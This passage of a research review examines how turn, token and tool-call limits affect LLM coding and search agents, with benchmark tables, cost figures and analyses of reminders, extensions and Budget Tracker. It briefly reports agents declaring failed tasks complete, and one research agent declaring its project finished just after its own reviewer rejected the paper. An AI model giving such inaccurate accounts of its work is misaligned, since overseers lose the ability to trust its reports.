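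The cap itself also partly explains why longer runs fail more often. A run that hits the limit is as long as a run can be, and it nearly always counts as a failure, whatever it might have done next. *SWE-smith* (2025) examined a coding agent built on a small open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. A cost or step limit ended more than half of the agent's failed runs, often before it had changed any source code. Some of those runs may have had no chance of success, but others may only have been slow, since the same agent solved 31 tasks after 40 or more steps.

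The most serious problem is selection. Hard tasks tend to take longer whether or not the agent solves them, and agents fail on them more often. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, which take 20 turns each, and solves 90. It also attempts 100 hard tasks, which take 60 turns each, and solves 30. Successful runs average 30 turns and failed runs average 55, even though successes and failures take the same number of turns on tasks of equal difficulty. A cap of 40 turns would lose all 30 of the hard tasks the agent can solve, which are a quarter of its successes.

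Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested for this effect in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 19 coding agents and 9,374 runs (the run count comes from *Failure as a Process*, 2026). When they pooled all the tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. When they compared runs on the same task, using only tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

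This is strong evidence that task difficulty explains much of the original pattern. It doesn't show that a particular agent would solve more tasks with more steps, because the comparison is between different agents. Better agents may simply read more code and test their changes more thoroughly.

In SceneActBench, configurations that used more of their step allowance tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.68), even though every configuration's own overall score rose between 10 and 150 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its allowance and GPT 5.4, at a medium reasoning setting, used 33%, but their scores were almost identical. Plotting success against the cap for one agent on a fixed set of tasks avoids confusing the effect of the cap with differences between agents or tasks.

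EngiWorld also shows how much the value of a higher cap can depend on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs by declaring the task complete, and Claude Opus 5 ended 74% that way. A higher cap would not have changed those results. Among agents that worked through screenshots, 55% of failures came at the turn limit. Extra turns might have helped in those runs, but the researchers didn't continue them to check.

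More turns might not have been enough for agents to complete the tasks involving several programs. Gao and colleagues tested four of these tasks in two versions. All 28 runs failed when they prescribed the programs and the order of work, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents could choose their own software and only the final design counted. Most of the difficulty seems to come from passing work from one program to another.

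Tight caps make sense where measured success has stopped rising with additional steps, as it had for Gemini 3.1 after 30 steps in ESI-BENCH. Elsewhere, a fixed cap cuts off runs that are likely to succeed along with those that are not. An agent or harness that could recognise the unpromising runs early would save more turns and lose fewer successes than a fixed cap.

### Rankings can change with the allowance

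Testers often give every model the same cap. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), for example, allows each model 250 steps. This is fair in one sense, but it measures each model's success rate at only one cap, and the models may rank differently at another.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It tested eleven coding agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user reports a fault and replies to the agent's attempts. A turn in this study is different because it begins with a message from the user, and the agent may make many tool calls before the user's next message. These are the shares of tasks that four leading agents had solved after one, two, four and eight turns.

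| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Claude Opus 5 after two and four, and GPT-6-Astra after eight. GPT-6-Astra's final lead is only one task (1.4 percentage points) over Claude Opus 5 and four tasks over Claude Fable 5.1, which also refused some tasks that count as failures. This final ranking is less certain than the earlier change, in which Claude Fable 5.1 lost its 14-task lead over GPT-6-Astra between the first turn and the fourth.

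Wu and colleagues also combine each agent's results into one number. An agent that solves a task on turn k of a possible K scores (K + 1 − k)/K, and an agent that never solves it scores zero. The average of these scores equals the average height of the success curve at caps of 1, 2, …, K turns. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on this measure and GPT-6-Astra fourth. The measure gives every cap equal weight, so a developer with a particular limit in mind would learn more from the curve at that limit.

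An extra user message also differs from an extra pass through the agent's loop because it can contain new information about the fault. Some agents may climb the ranking because they use feedback better, and raising the step cap alone would not give them that feedback. The changes in ranking in SceneActBench are more direct evidence about step caps, since its agents received no feedback from a user or an evaluator.

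A tight cap can also hide the benefit of training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compares models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. Each model had eight attempts at a task, with at most T interactions per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better only when T was large. When T was small, some tasks were impossible for any model. Both models also left many of the possible tasks unsolved, and the trained one had no advantage on the possible tasks.

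## Turn limits in coding agents

Only new runs can show how a limit affects an agent that knows about it. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) ran coding agents under several stated limits.

### Limits set from the agent's own runs

Gao and Peng, who work at ByteDance, used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They drew the tasks at random while keeping each software project's share about the same. They tested their company's open-source TRAE Agent, which can edit files, run shell commands and call a tool named `task_done` to mark the work complete. The harness then saves the agent's code changes as a patch. They ran the agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 4.1. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond to a limit differently.

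Gao and Peng first ran each model on every task with no turn limit. They then set three limits for each model, at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns it had used in those runs. The limits were 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude, about 19, 29 and 45 for Gemini, and about 39, 50 and 66 for GPT 4.1. After every tool result, the harness added the line "ENVIRONMENT REMINDER: You have X turns left to complete the task." It ended the run when no turns remained.

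The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total cost of the 100 tasks.

| Model | No limit | 75th percentile | 50th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75%, $585 | 71%, $447 | 63%, $384 | 60%, $313 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63%, $408 | 65%, $129 | 52%, $82 | 26%, $51 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62%, $322 | 57%, $198 | 57%, $163 | 49%, $120 |

Gao and Peng recommend setting the turn limit at the 75th percentile. At that limit, costs fell by 24% for Claude, 68% for Gemini and 38% for GPT 4.1, while solve rates changed by only a few percentage points.

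Gemini saved the most because a few very long runs accounted for much of its spending. Its limit cut turns by 28% but cut the text the model read by 65%. For Claude, whose runs varied less in length, the reductions were 13% and 24%. Google also charged more for prompts of over 200,000 tokens, and Gemini's bill at the 75th percentile shows that no prompt was that long.

At the tightest limit, Gemini's solve rate dropped sharply to 26%, and it produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks. Gao and Peng contrast this "threshold effect" with the gradual decline of the other two models. But the tightest limit was 19 turns for Gemini and 44 for Claude. At about 45 turns, Gemini solved 65% of the tasks, compared with Claude's 60% at 44, so Claude's solve rate might also have dropped sharply at 19 turns.

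### What 100 tasks can show

Gao and Peng ran each condition once. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a solve rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100), or 4.3 points at 75% and 4.8 points at 63%. Comparing two conditions on the same tasks removes part of this error, since a hard task is hard in both. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) estimated the remaining error when a coding agent attempts each SWE-bench Verified task once per condition. For one agent, the difference between two conditions had a standard error of 2.7 points with 178 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.6 points with 100.

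Gemini's gain of two tasks under the 75th-percentile limit is therefore no evidence that a limit improves its work, although Gao and Peng suggest that "a moderate sense of urgency" helped. Claude's loss of four tasks and GPT 4.1's loss of five could also be chance. Together, the three models solved 193 tasks under this limit and 200 without one. The true loss could be zero, or it could be more than 14 tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point change by comparing independent runs would take about 1,200 tasks, more than twice as many as the benchmark contains.

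The losses at the 25th percentile are too large to be due to chance. Claude solved 15 fewer tasks than with no limit, Gemini 37 fewer and GPT 4.1 13 fewer. The savings are also convincing, because they appear for every model at every limit and grow as the limit tightens.

The dollar amounts are less realistic because Gao and Peng switched off prompt caching to compare the models consistently. If 98.6% of the input had cost a tenth of the normal price, as under the near-ideal caching that Kumar and Pandey studied, the reported token counts would imply savings at the 75th percentile of about 21% for Claude, 57% for Gemini and 37% for GPT 4.1. These percentages are fairly close to the reported ones, but Claude's saving on the 100 tasks falls from $138 to about $19.

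The last few successes cost much more than the average one, as in the earlier invented example. Without caching, and if the solve rates are taken at face value, Claude's four additional successes with no limit cost about $35 each, compared with an average of $6.30 per success with the limit at the 75th percentile.

### What the reminder contributes

Gao and Peng also compare their results with an estimate of what the same limits would do without a reminder.

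| Limit | Claude with / without reminder | Gemini with / without reminder | GPT 4.1 with / without reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60% / 24% | 26% / 20% | 49% / 24% |
| 50th percentile | 63% / 46% | 52% / 39% | 57% / 40% |
| 75th percentile | 71% / 63% | 65% / 54% | 57% / 54% |

The figures without reminders come from the unlimited runs rather than new ones, with a success counted as a failure if it needed more turns than the limit. This is a valid way to calculate the effect of an unannounced cap, provided that the harness discards the work from truncated runs. A cap at the 25th percentile truncates about three quarters of the runs by definition, so under that rule no model could have solved much more than a quarter of the tasks.

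Gao and Peng's retry rule could also have made the comparison unfair. It allowed up to three attempts at a task if the agent produced no patch, while the recalculated figures allow a truncated run only one. The agents with reminders would therefore have had an advantage if they had retried, but the turn counts suggest that they didn't. Gemini produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks. Three full attempts at each of those would have taken 63 × 3 × 19 = 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. One attempt at each would have taken 1,197 turns, leaving about 15 for each of the other 37 tasks, which is plausible. If Gemini did make further attempts, the total omits them, and the reported cost may be too low as well.

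The reminder seems mainly to help agents submit a patch before their turns run out. Only 27 of Claude's unlimited runs had ended by turn 44. When told it had 44 turns, Claude produced 84 patches, of which 60 (71%) were correct, compared with 75% when it had no limit. For GPT 4.1, 66% of patches were correct at the tightest limit and 62% with no limit. The limits therefore did little visible harm to the quality of the patches, although the tasks that yielded no patch were probably harder than average, which would raise the percentage of correct patches.

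Without a turn limit, 12 of Claude's 25 longest runs succeeded. A silent cap at the 75th percentile would have cut off all 12, while Claude with a reminder solved only four fewer tasks than it did with no limit.

A harness could avoid some of this loss by submitting the files as they stand at the cap, without telling the agent anything. Yang and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, with a cap at the 75th percentile. The cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost. It lowered the solve rate by 8 to 16 percentage points when truncated runs counted as failures, but by at most 4.3 points when the harness submitted the current patch. In a harness that already submits unfinished work, a reminder would therefore add less than Gao and Peng's comparison suggests. A harness can use both, and a reminder may still prevent a run from ending halfway through an edit.

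### A reminder tested against a neutral sentence

Any sentence added to a prompt can change how a model behaves, so a fair test of a reminder needs a control message of similar length. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment with token limits. The agent repaired single functions. On each turn, it proposed a complete program and was told how many hidden tests the program passed. In the main comparison, a small open model ran each of 136 tasks four times per condition, with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two repair attempts.

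| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No enforced cap or message | 73.5% |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% |

Stating the budget raised the share of tasks solved by 4.4 points, but a neutral sentence saying that the task was one item in a batch of evaluations raised it by 7.2 points. The first gain is therefore not evidence that knowing the budget helps. The agent that knew its budget solved 2.8 points fewer tasks than the agent given the neutral sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points fewer to 0.7 points more. A countdown on every turn did not help either. In a smaller test, agents with the countdown solved 58.0% of the tasks and agents with a neutral line solved 58.7%.

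Gao and Peng had no neutral message, so some of their reminder's apparent effect may come simply from adding an extra line. But a seven-point effect is much smaller than Claude's 36-point gap at the 25th percentile. The two experiments also gave the agent quite different opportunities to use the information. Nabi and colleagues' harness automatically tested the program the agent produced each turn, so the agent never had unsubmitted work and had little reason to wrap up. With two attempts, it also had almost no room to pace itself. An agent working through a large repository, by contrast, can choose whether to read for another ten turns or edit immediately.

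Nabi and colleagues suggest that a stated limit on turns could be more useful than one on tokens, because an agent can count its turns but has difficulty estimating its token use.

Developers of other benchmarks have added reminders after seeing agents fail to hand in their work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), the harness allowed 120 commands and told the agent how many it had used. The researchers added the count because agents without it tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild programs from scratch, the harness waits until fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain, then tells the agent to wrap up and make sure its program compiles. This doesn't interrupt the early turns, but an agent that still needs 30 turns when the warning appears can only submit unfinished work.

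Raising an agent's step limit can increase how often it submits work before it improves the quality of that work. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested agents on turning a written specification into automated checks for a program. When the limit rose from 30 to 50 steps, two agents built on open models submitted checks for 95% of the tasks, up from 68% and 77%. The submitted checks became more faithful to the specification only when the limit rose from 50 to 80, so a developer who tracked only the submission rate would have stopped raising the limit too early.

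### Stating a low limit and then extending it

In Gao and Peng's last experiment, the harness gave the agent a low turn limit and extended it once if the agent had not finished. The agent then received a message that it had used all its turns and was "granted an additional X turns to continue and complete the task."

Claude, for example, started with 44 turns and could receive 8 more, giving it the same maximum as the agent that started with all 52. Until turn 44, the two runs differed only in the number shown in the reminders, so any systematic difference in that period comes from that number.

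| Model | Limits, as percentiles | Solved: extended / fixed | Cost: extended / fixed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25th, then 50th | 64% / 63% | $324 / $384 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25th, then 50th | 55% / 52% | $78 / $82 | 6% |
| GPT 4.1 | 25th, then 50th | 57% / 57% | $123 / $163 | 24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50th, then 75th | 70% / 71% | $387 / $447 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50th, then 75th | 64% / 65% | $98 / $129 | 24% |
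| GPT 4.1 | 50th, then 75th | 59% / 57% | $174 / $198 | 12% |

The savings range from 6% to 24%. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 24%, which is correct only for the higher pair of limits. The number of tasks solved differed by at most three in either direction, which suggests that agents with extensions solve about as many tasks for less money. The experiment doesn't show that extensions help agents solve more.

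Gao and Peng attribute the savings to better allocation, arguing that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks. But an agent that finishes an easy task on turn 20 costs the same whether the limit is 44 or 52. The savings are easier to explain if agents adjust their pace to the limit they see, exploring or checking more when it is high.

Gemini's small saving at the lower pair of limits supports the idea that an agent can compensate for having fewer turns in other ways. Gemini used 11% fewer turns with the extension than with the fixed limit, but wrote 38% more text per turn. Its output tokens were expensive, so the extra text offset part of the saving from using fewer turns.

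The same data can be used to estimate the extension's own effect, because an agent with a fixed limit at the 25th percentile receives the same messages as one with an extension until its turns run out. Gemini solved 26% of the tasks with only the lower limit and 55% with the extension, for $26 more. GPT 4.1 went from 49% to 57% for $3 more, and Claude from 60% to 64% for $12 more. Only Gemini's gain is far larger than chance would explain, but the number of tasks without a patch fell for all three models, from 16 to 3 in Claude's case. Many of these agents seem to have been close to finishing when their turns ran out.

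### One task with and without an extension

Gao and Peng illustrate the extension with a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, that required changes to several related database expression classes. With a fixed limit of 64 turns, Claude looked through many files, then spent more than 30 turns writing and repairing one test script meant to cover 15 classes at once. Claude had used over 50 turns by the time the script worked, and it reached the limit before producing a patch.

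In the other run, Claude started with 52 turns. It went straight to the relevant files, searched for classes that already had the required marker, and added the marker to the remaining classes one by one. It finished the edits just as its turns ran out, then used the 12 extra turns to run tests and submit the patch.

Gao and Peng repeated each condition ten times. Claude solved the task four times with the extension and twice with the fixed limit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had also chosen the task because the two original runs came out differently, and such contrasts usually shrink on repetition. The original runs show how an agent might use fewer turns, but a low limit did not reliably make Claude work that way.

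### Handing the task to a stronger model

When an agent reaches its time limit, a harness can pass the task to a larger model instead of giving the same agent more time. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* describes a system in which GLM-4.7-Flash attempts each task first, and the larger GLM-4.7 takes over if the small model fails or exceeds the limit. In a simulation based on recorded runs, this system used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than GLM-4.7 alone and solved as many tasks.

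The large model starts from the original code, without the small model's work. This protects it from a bad start but discards anything useful, and the user waits for both attempts. An extension suits an agent that is nearly done, as Claude was in the Django example, whereas a stronger model makes more sense when the first agent is unlikely to succeed with any number of turns. Neither scheme distinguishes between these cases, although a harness could use results from earlier runs to do so.

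### Instructions that take more turns than the agent has

A developer's instructions on how to work can also use up an agent's turns. Many software projects now include a guidance file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, that explains how to run the tests or where to find particular code. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) tested whether the value of such guidance depends on the step limit.

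Shepard and Albrecht used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One version of the agent received no guidance. Another received a static file that summarized the project's structure and gave general advice, such as running the smallest relevant test first. For the third, they refined the static file over three to five rounds. In each round, the model invented small bugs, tried to fix them using the file, judged its attempts and revised the guidance. The refined files tended to prescribe reproducing the fault, tracing it to the responsible code and only then writing a patch.

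| Guidance | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Static | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Refined | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

At 50 steps, the agent with refined guidance had a solve rate 6.4 points lower than the agent with static guidance, and it also solved fewer tasks than the agent with no guidance. At 200 steps, it solved the most. According to Shepard and Albrecht, 50 steps were enough to begin the prescribed investigation but not to produce a patch, whereas the simpler static advice left enough steps to do both.

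Other figures in the study fit this explanation. With a 50-step limit, 55% to 60% of the patches that the benchmark could evaluate were correct, whatever guidance the agent had, so the agent with refined guidance must have fallen behind mainly because it produced fewer usable patches. With a 200-step limit, it also made better use of late turns, writing 12.6% of its patches after step 100, compared with 4.0% for the agent with no guidance.

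The results at 25, 50 and 100 steps come from a single run per task. When Shepard and Albrecht repeated the 200-step test four times, the solve rate without guidance varied between 22.8% and 27.8%. The slight fall in the refined agent's solve rate between 25 and 50 steps is therefore negligible. At 50 steps, it trailed static guidance by more than this variation, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test needs repeating.

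Raising the limit from 25 to 200 steps multiplied token use by 2.3 for the agent with no guidance, without a clear improvement. Shepard and Albrecht examined 43 tasks that this agent solved with 50 steps but failed with 100. In 18 of them, the 100-step run explored a different path. The agent wrote a correct patch and then spoiled it in only two tasks, so extra turns rarely did direct harm.

The study also tested having the harness ask the model for a patch when a run reached the limit without one. The model had to write it immediately, using the issue and whatever the agent had found. At 200 steps, this happened in roughly 1,400 of 6,000 runs, and only five of the resulting patches were correct. A forced final answer may be reasonable for a search agent, but when a coding agent runs out of steps, submitting the edits it has already made, as in Yang and colleagues' test, works much better.

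Guidance that suits one model can also make another waste steps. When Shepard and Albrecht gave Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano the guidance refined for Qwen, Nemotron often described what it would do without issuing a command. It reached the 200-step limit on 83 tasks, compared with 11 under guidance refined for it, and its solve rate fell from 27.0% to 13.2%. Shepard and Albrecht recommend matching the guidance to both the model and the step limit. A developer who lowers the step limit to save money may also have to shorten the instructions.

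### Two limits in CodeClash

An agent may face several limits at once, and it must stop when it reaches the first one. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents write programs that compete in games such as poker and simulated tank combat. A tournament has 15 rounds, and before each one the agents can study the results and revise their code. Each agent is limited to 30 turns and one dollar per round.

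After every command, the harness showed the agent its current step, the 30-step limit, the money spent so far and the one-dollar limit. The dollar limit was partly meant to discourage agents from filling the conversation with entire files or repetitive output. When an agent reached either limit, its code competed as it stood. The opening instructions therefore warned agents not to run out of steps or money while changing the game logic, because a half-finished edit could make the entry invalid. Running out while writing notes or tests was acceptable.

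The dollar limit never ended a run in 1,680 tournaments, but some models frequently used all 30 turns. The Anthropic models and Qwen3-Coder typically took between 22 and 27 turns per round, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini rarely took more than 15. For this task and these prices, only the turn limit restricted the agents, although the prospect of a cost limit may have kept some of them from printing large files. All the agents saw the running note, so the results cannot show whether it changed their behaviour.

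Models that used more turns did not win more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first and usually took 23 turns, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 came close behind with about 15. Qwen3-Coder used much of its turn allowance and finished last. A higher limit would not have changed most rounds played by the models that stopped at about 15 turns. Whether it would have helped the others is unknown because the main tournaments all used the same limit.

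## Call budgets in search agents: unspent calls, breadth and depth

Search agents often leave much of their budget unused, as did the CodeClash agents that stopped after about 15 of their 30 turns. Liu and colleagues ran a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on BrowseComp with one limit on searches and an equal limit on page visits, and did not tell it about either.

| Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages visited | Cost per question |
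|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |

With a limit ten times as high, the agent made less than twice as many searches. When allowed 100 searches and 100 page visits, it left about 86 searches and 99 page visits unused, although it failed on seven out of eight questions. It usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck. There was still room in the context window.

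Even the small gain in accuracy may be partly due to chance. Only 9.2% of the runs reached the limit of 30 searches, and a higher limit could have helped only those. More than a fifth of those runs would have had to succeed after about five extra searches each to produce the 2.1-point rise between the limits of 30 and 100. Accuracy varied by 1.2 points across repeated runs at the limit of 100.

Using more of the allowance doesn't guarantee better results either. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 30 searches under the limit of 100, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and answered 10.0% of the questions correctly.

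Unspent calls are harmless when an agent has finished its work. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that looks up answers in a structured database and knows its call limit. On the larger of two question sets, raising the limit from 10 to 30 calls cut truncated runs from 118 to 11, out of 258. Above 30, accuracy stayed flat and the agent settled at about 13 turns, stopping because it had the information it needed. The BrowseComp agent, by contrast, mostly stopped without the right answer.

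### Agents that could see what they had left

Agents can underspend even when they know how much of their budget remains, though not knowing may explain why the BrowseComp agent left calls unused. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a research question each, six days, $3,000 in API credit and separate credit for experiments. The agents could check their spending at any time and, according to their logs, often did. Their instructions encouraged them to use whatever remained. One agent spent just over a third of its API credit and the other about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing tool had rejected the paper.

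Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents had little sense of how much they could do in an hour. Spending more might not have fixed the papers, since the human reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. In a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Restarting an agent prevents underspending, but the agent still has to decide what to spend the money on.

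A larger budget can also fail to change which tools an agent chooses. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), every tool has a stated price, such as 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a research tool that investigates a question in depth. When the budget became large enough to cover the research tool, GPT-5.4's use of it rose from 0% to only 3%. In one task with a budget of 480 units, GPT-5.4 spent 228 on cheaper searches and gave up with 252 left, 8 too few for the research tool it needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, exceeded the budget on 99% of the tasks that a cheap search could have solved.

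### Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues designed Budget Tracker to help search agents use their budgets better. It is only text that the harness adds to the conversation, so it needs no training. At the start of a run, the agent learns that it has separate budgets for search queries and web pages, and receives advice for four levels of remaining budget.

| Budget left | Advice on searches | Advice on pages |
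|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Three to five varied queries at once | Up to two or three |
| 30% to 70% | Two or three precise queries | One or two |
| 10% to 30% | One tightly focused query | At most one |
| Under 10% | One, and only if essential | One, and only if essential |

After each tool result, the harness appends the number of queries and pages the agent has used and the number it has left. The agent reads these figures before choosing its next action and is instructed to justify its choice of tool based on the remaining budget.

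With a limit of 100 calls per tool, Budget Tracker improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 Chinese questions, and HLE-Search has 200 questions that require searching, taken from the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are averages of three runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Model | Tracker | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
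|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 14.6 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 9.7 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 0.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 10.7 ± 0.2 | 28.7 ± 1.7 | 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 12.2 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 1.2 | 23.0 ± 0.5 |

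The gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several are no larger than the spread between runs, and on HLE-Search two points amount to four questions. But all nine comparisons showed an improvement, and the chance of that would be one in 512 if the tracker made no difference and the comparisons were independent. They share models and questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

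Liu and colleagues also compared an agent that had the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool with an untracked agent that had a limit of 100. The tracked agent answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly and the untracked one 12.6%. By the combined measure of token and tool costs described earlier, the tracked agent cost 6.8 cents per question, 31% less than the untracked agent's 9.9 cents. The agents' search use differed much less than their limits did. The untracked agent used only 14 of its 100 searches, and the tracked agent used 8.5, which is 40% fewer.

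When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracked agent cost 6.8 cents per question, 31% more than the untracked agent's 5.2 cents, and answered 2.5 more questions correctly per hundred. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about 64 cents. The untracked agent with the limit of 10 had the lowest average cost per correct answer, about 50 cents, compared with 53 cents for the tracked agent and 79 cents for the untracked agent with the limit of 100.

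The tracker made a much larger difference in a coding test on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Flash. With a limit of 50 calls, it raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls stayed at about 46. The coding agents were close to their limit, so many needed to finish sooner, as in Gao and Peng's experiments. The search agents rarely came near a limit of 100, so the tracker must have helped them in some other way.

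### The count and the advice beside it

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the count from that of the advice, because the tracked agents received both and the untracked agents received neither. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to budget awareness and show runs in which the agent mentions its remaining budget and changes its approach, but the advice tells the agent how to change.

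With a limit of 100 queries, the agent stays in the top band until it has used 31, so for all of an ordinary-length run the advice is to send several varied queries at once. With a limit of 10, a first batch of four queries moves the agent to the second band, where the advice is to send more precise queries. Much of the reported adaptation could come from following these instructions, although the agent would still need the count to know which ones apply.

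A clean test would include one agent that sees only the count, one that gets only general advice to search widely and then narrow down, and one that reads a neutral message of similar length. The neutral message is an important control because a neutral sentence helped Nabi and colleagues' repair agent at least as much as a stated budget did. Results from the research agents that could check how much of their budget they had used also suggest that the number alone may do little, though those agents worked on a very different task.

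Budget Tracker has had less success with two small models answering questions about code repositories. Choi, Han and Lee (2026) tested it on them in *JET* and judged the prompting methods they tried either ineffective or costly there. They note that the remaining budget doesn't show how much useful information the agent has gathered.

### Breadth and depth

A search agent can use its next call to look for new candidates, which adds breadth, or to check a candidate it already has, which adds depth. Suppose an agent must find a novelist who trained as a surveyor, was born in a port town and dedicated a second book to a former teacher. It adds breadth by searching for novelists who trained as surveyors, and depth by opening a page about one of them to look for the dedication.

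If finding a candidate takes one call and checking it fully takes three, an agent with 20 calls can find and check five candidates. It could find more by checking each one less carefully, but it would then be more likely to accept a wrong one. The best choice changes as calls run out. With three calls left, the agent can fully check a candidate it has already found, but it can't find and fully check a new one.

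Searches roughly measure breadth and page visits roughly measure depth, since snippets help to find candidates and full pages help to check them. With a limit of 10, Liu and colleagues' untracked agent visited 0.60 pages per question and the tracked one 1.09, while searches rose only from 7.9 to 8.5. Page visits therefore made up about 11% of the tracked agent's calls, compared with 7% for the untracked agent. Even so, about one page per question is very little for questions with several conditions to check.

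### How BATS manages breadth and depth

The same study introduces BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), a more elaborate system that includes Budget Tracker. BATS adds planning instructions and a separate prompt that instructs a model to check each proposed answer.

The agent first sorts the clues in a question into two groups. Exploration clues are broad requirements, such as a profession or date of birth, that can produce a list of candidates. Verification clues are narrow details that can confirm or exclude a candidate. In the example above, the surveying career is an exploration clue and the dedication is a verification clue. The agent starts by searching for one or two exploration clues. Starting with a verification clue occasionally leads straight to the answer, but a search for an obscure dedication could use up many calls and find nothing.

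The agent then writes a plan as a tree, with separate branches for different candidates or approaches. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records the searches and page visits the step used. Failed steps stay in the plan so that the agent doesn't repeat them. As results arrive, the agent adds or closes branches based on what it has learned and how much budget remains.

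When the agent proposes an answer, the verifier goes through the question's clues one at a time and labels each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far. It then makes one of three decisions:

- It accepts the answer if every clue is satisfied.
- It continues the current approach if only a few clues remain unverified, the reasoning looks sound and the budget allows more checking.
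- It changes direction if the approach has reached a dead end, if repeated calls have failed, or if too little budget remains to repair the current plan.

The last condition is odd, because starting over usually takes more calls than finishing a check.

After a decision to continue or change direction, the verifier writes a summary that covers the useful findings and the cause of the failure and suggests what to try next. This summary can replace the long history, so the next attempt starts with fewer tokens and doesn't have to rediscover everything. The agent also begins a new attempt after the verifier accepts an answer, and it continues until it exhausts either the search budget or the page budget. A model then chooses among the accepted answers. If there are none, the harness returns the last answer proposed.

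### What BATS gains and what it costs

With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6% on BrowseComp, from 31.5% to 46.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and from 20.5% to 27.0% on HLE-Search. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on all three benchmarks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have much higher baseline accuracy. In the tests of parallel calls described earlier, GPT-5 answered about two thirds of the first hundred BrowseComp questions without BATS.

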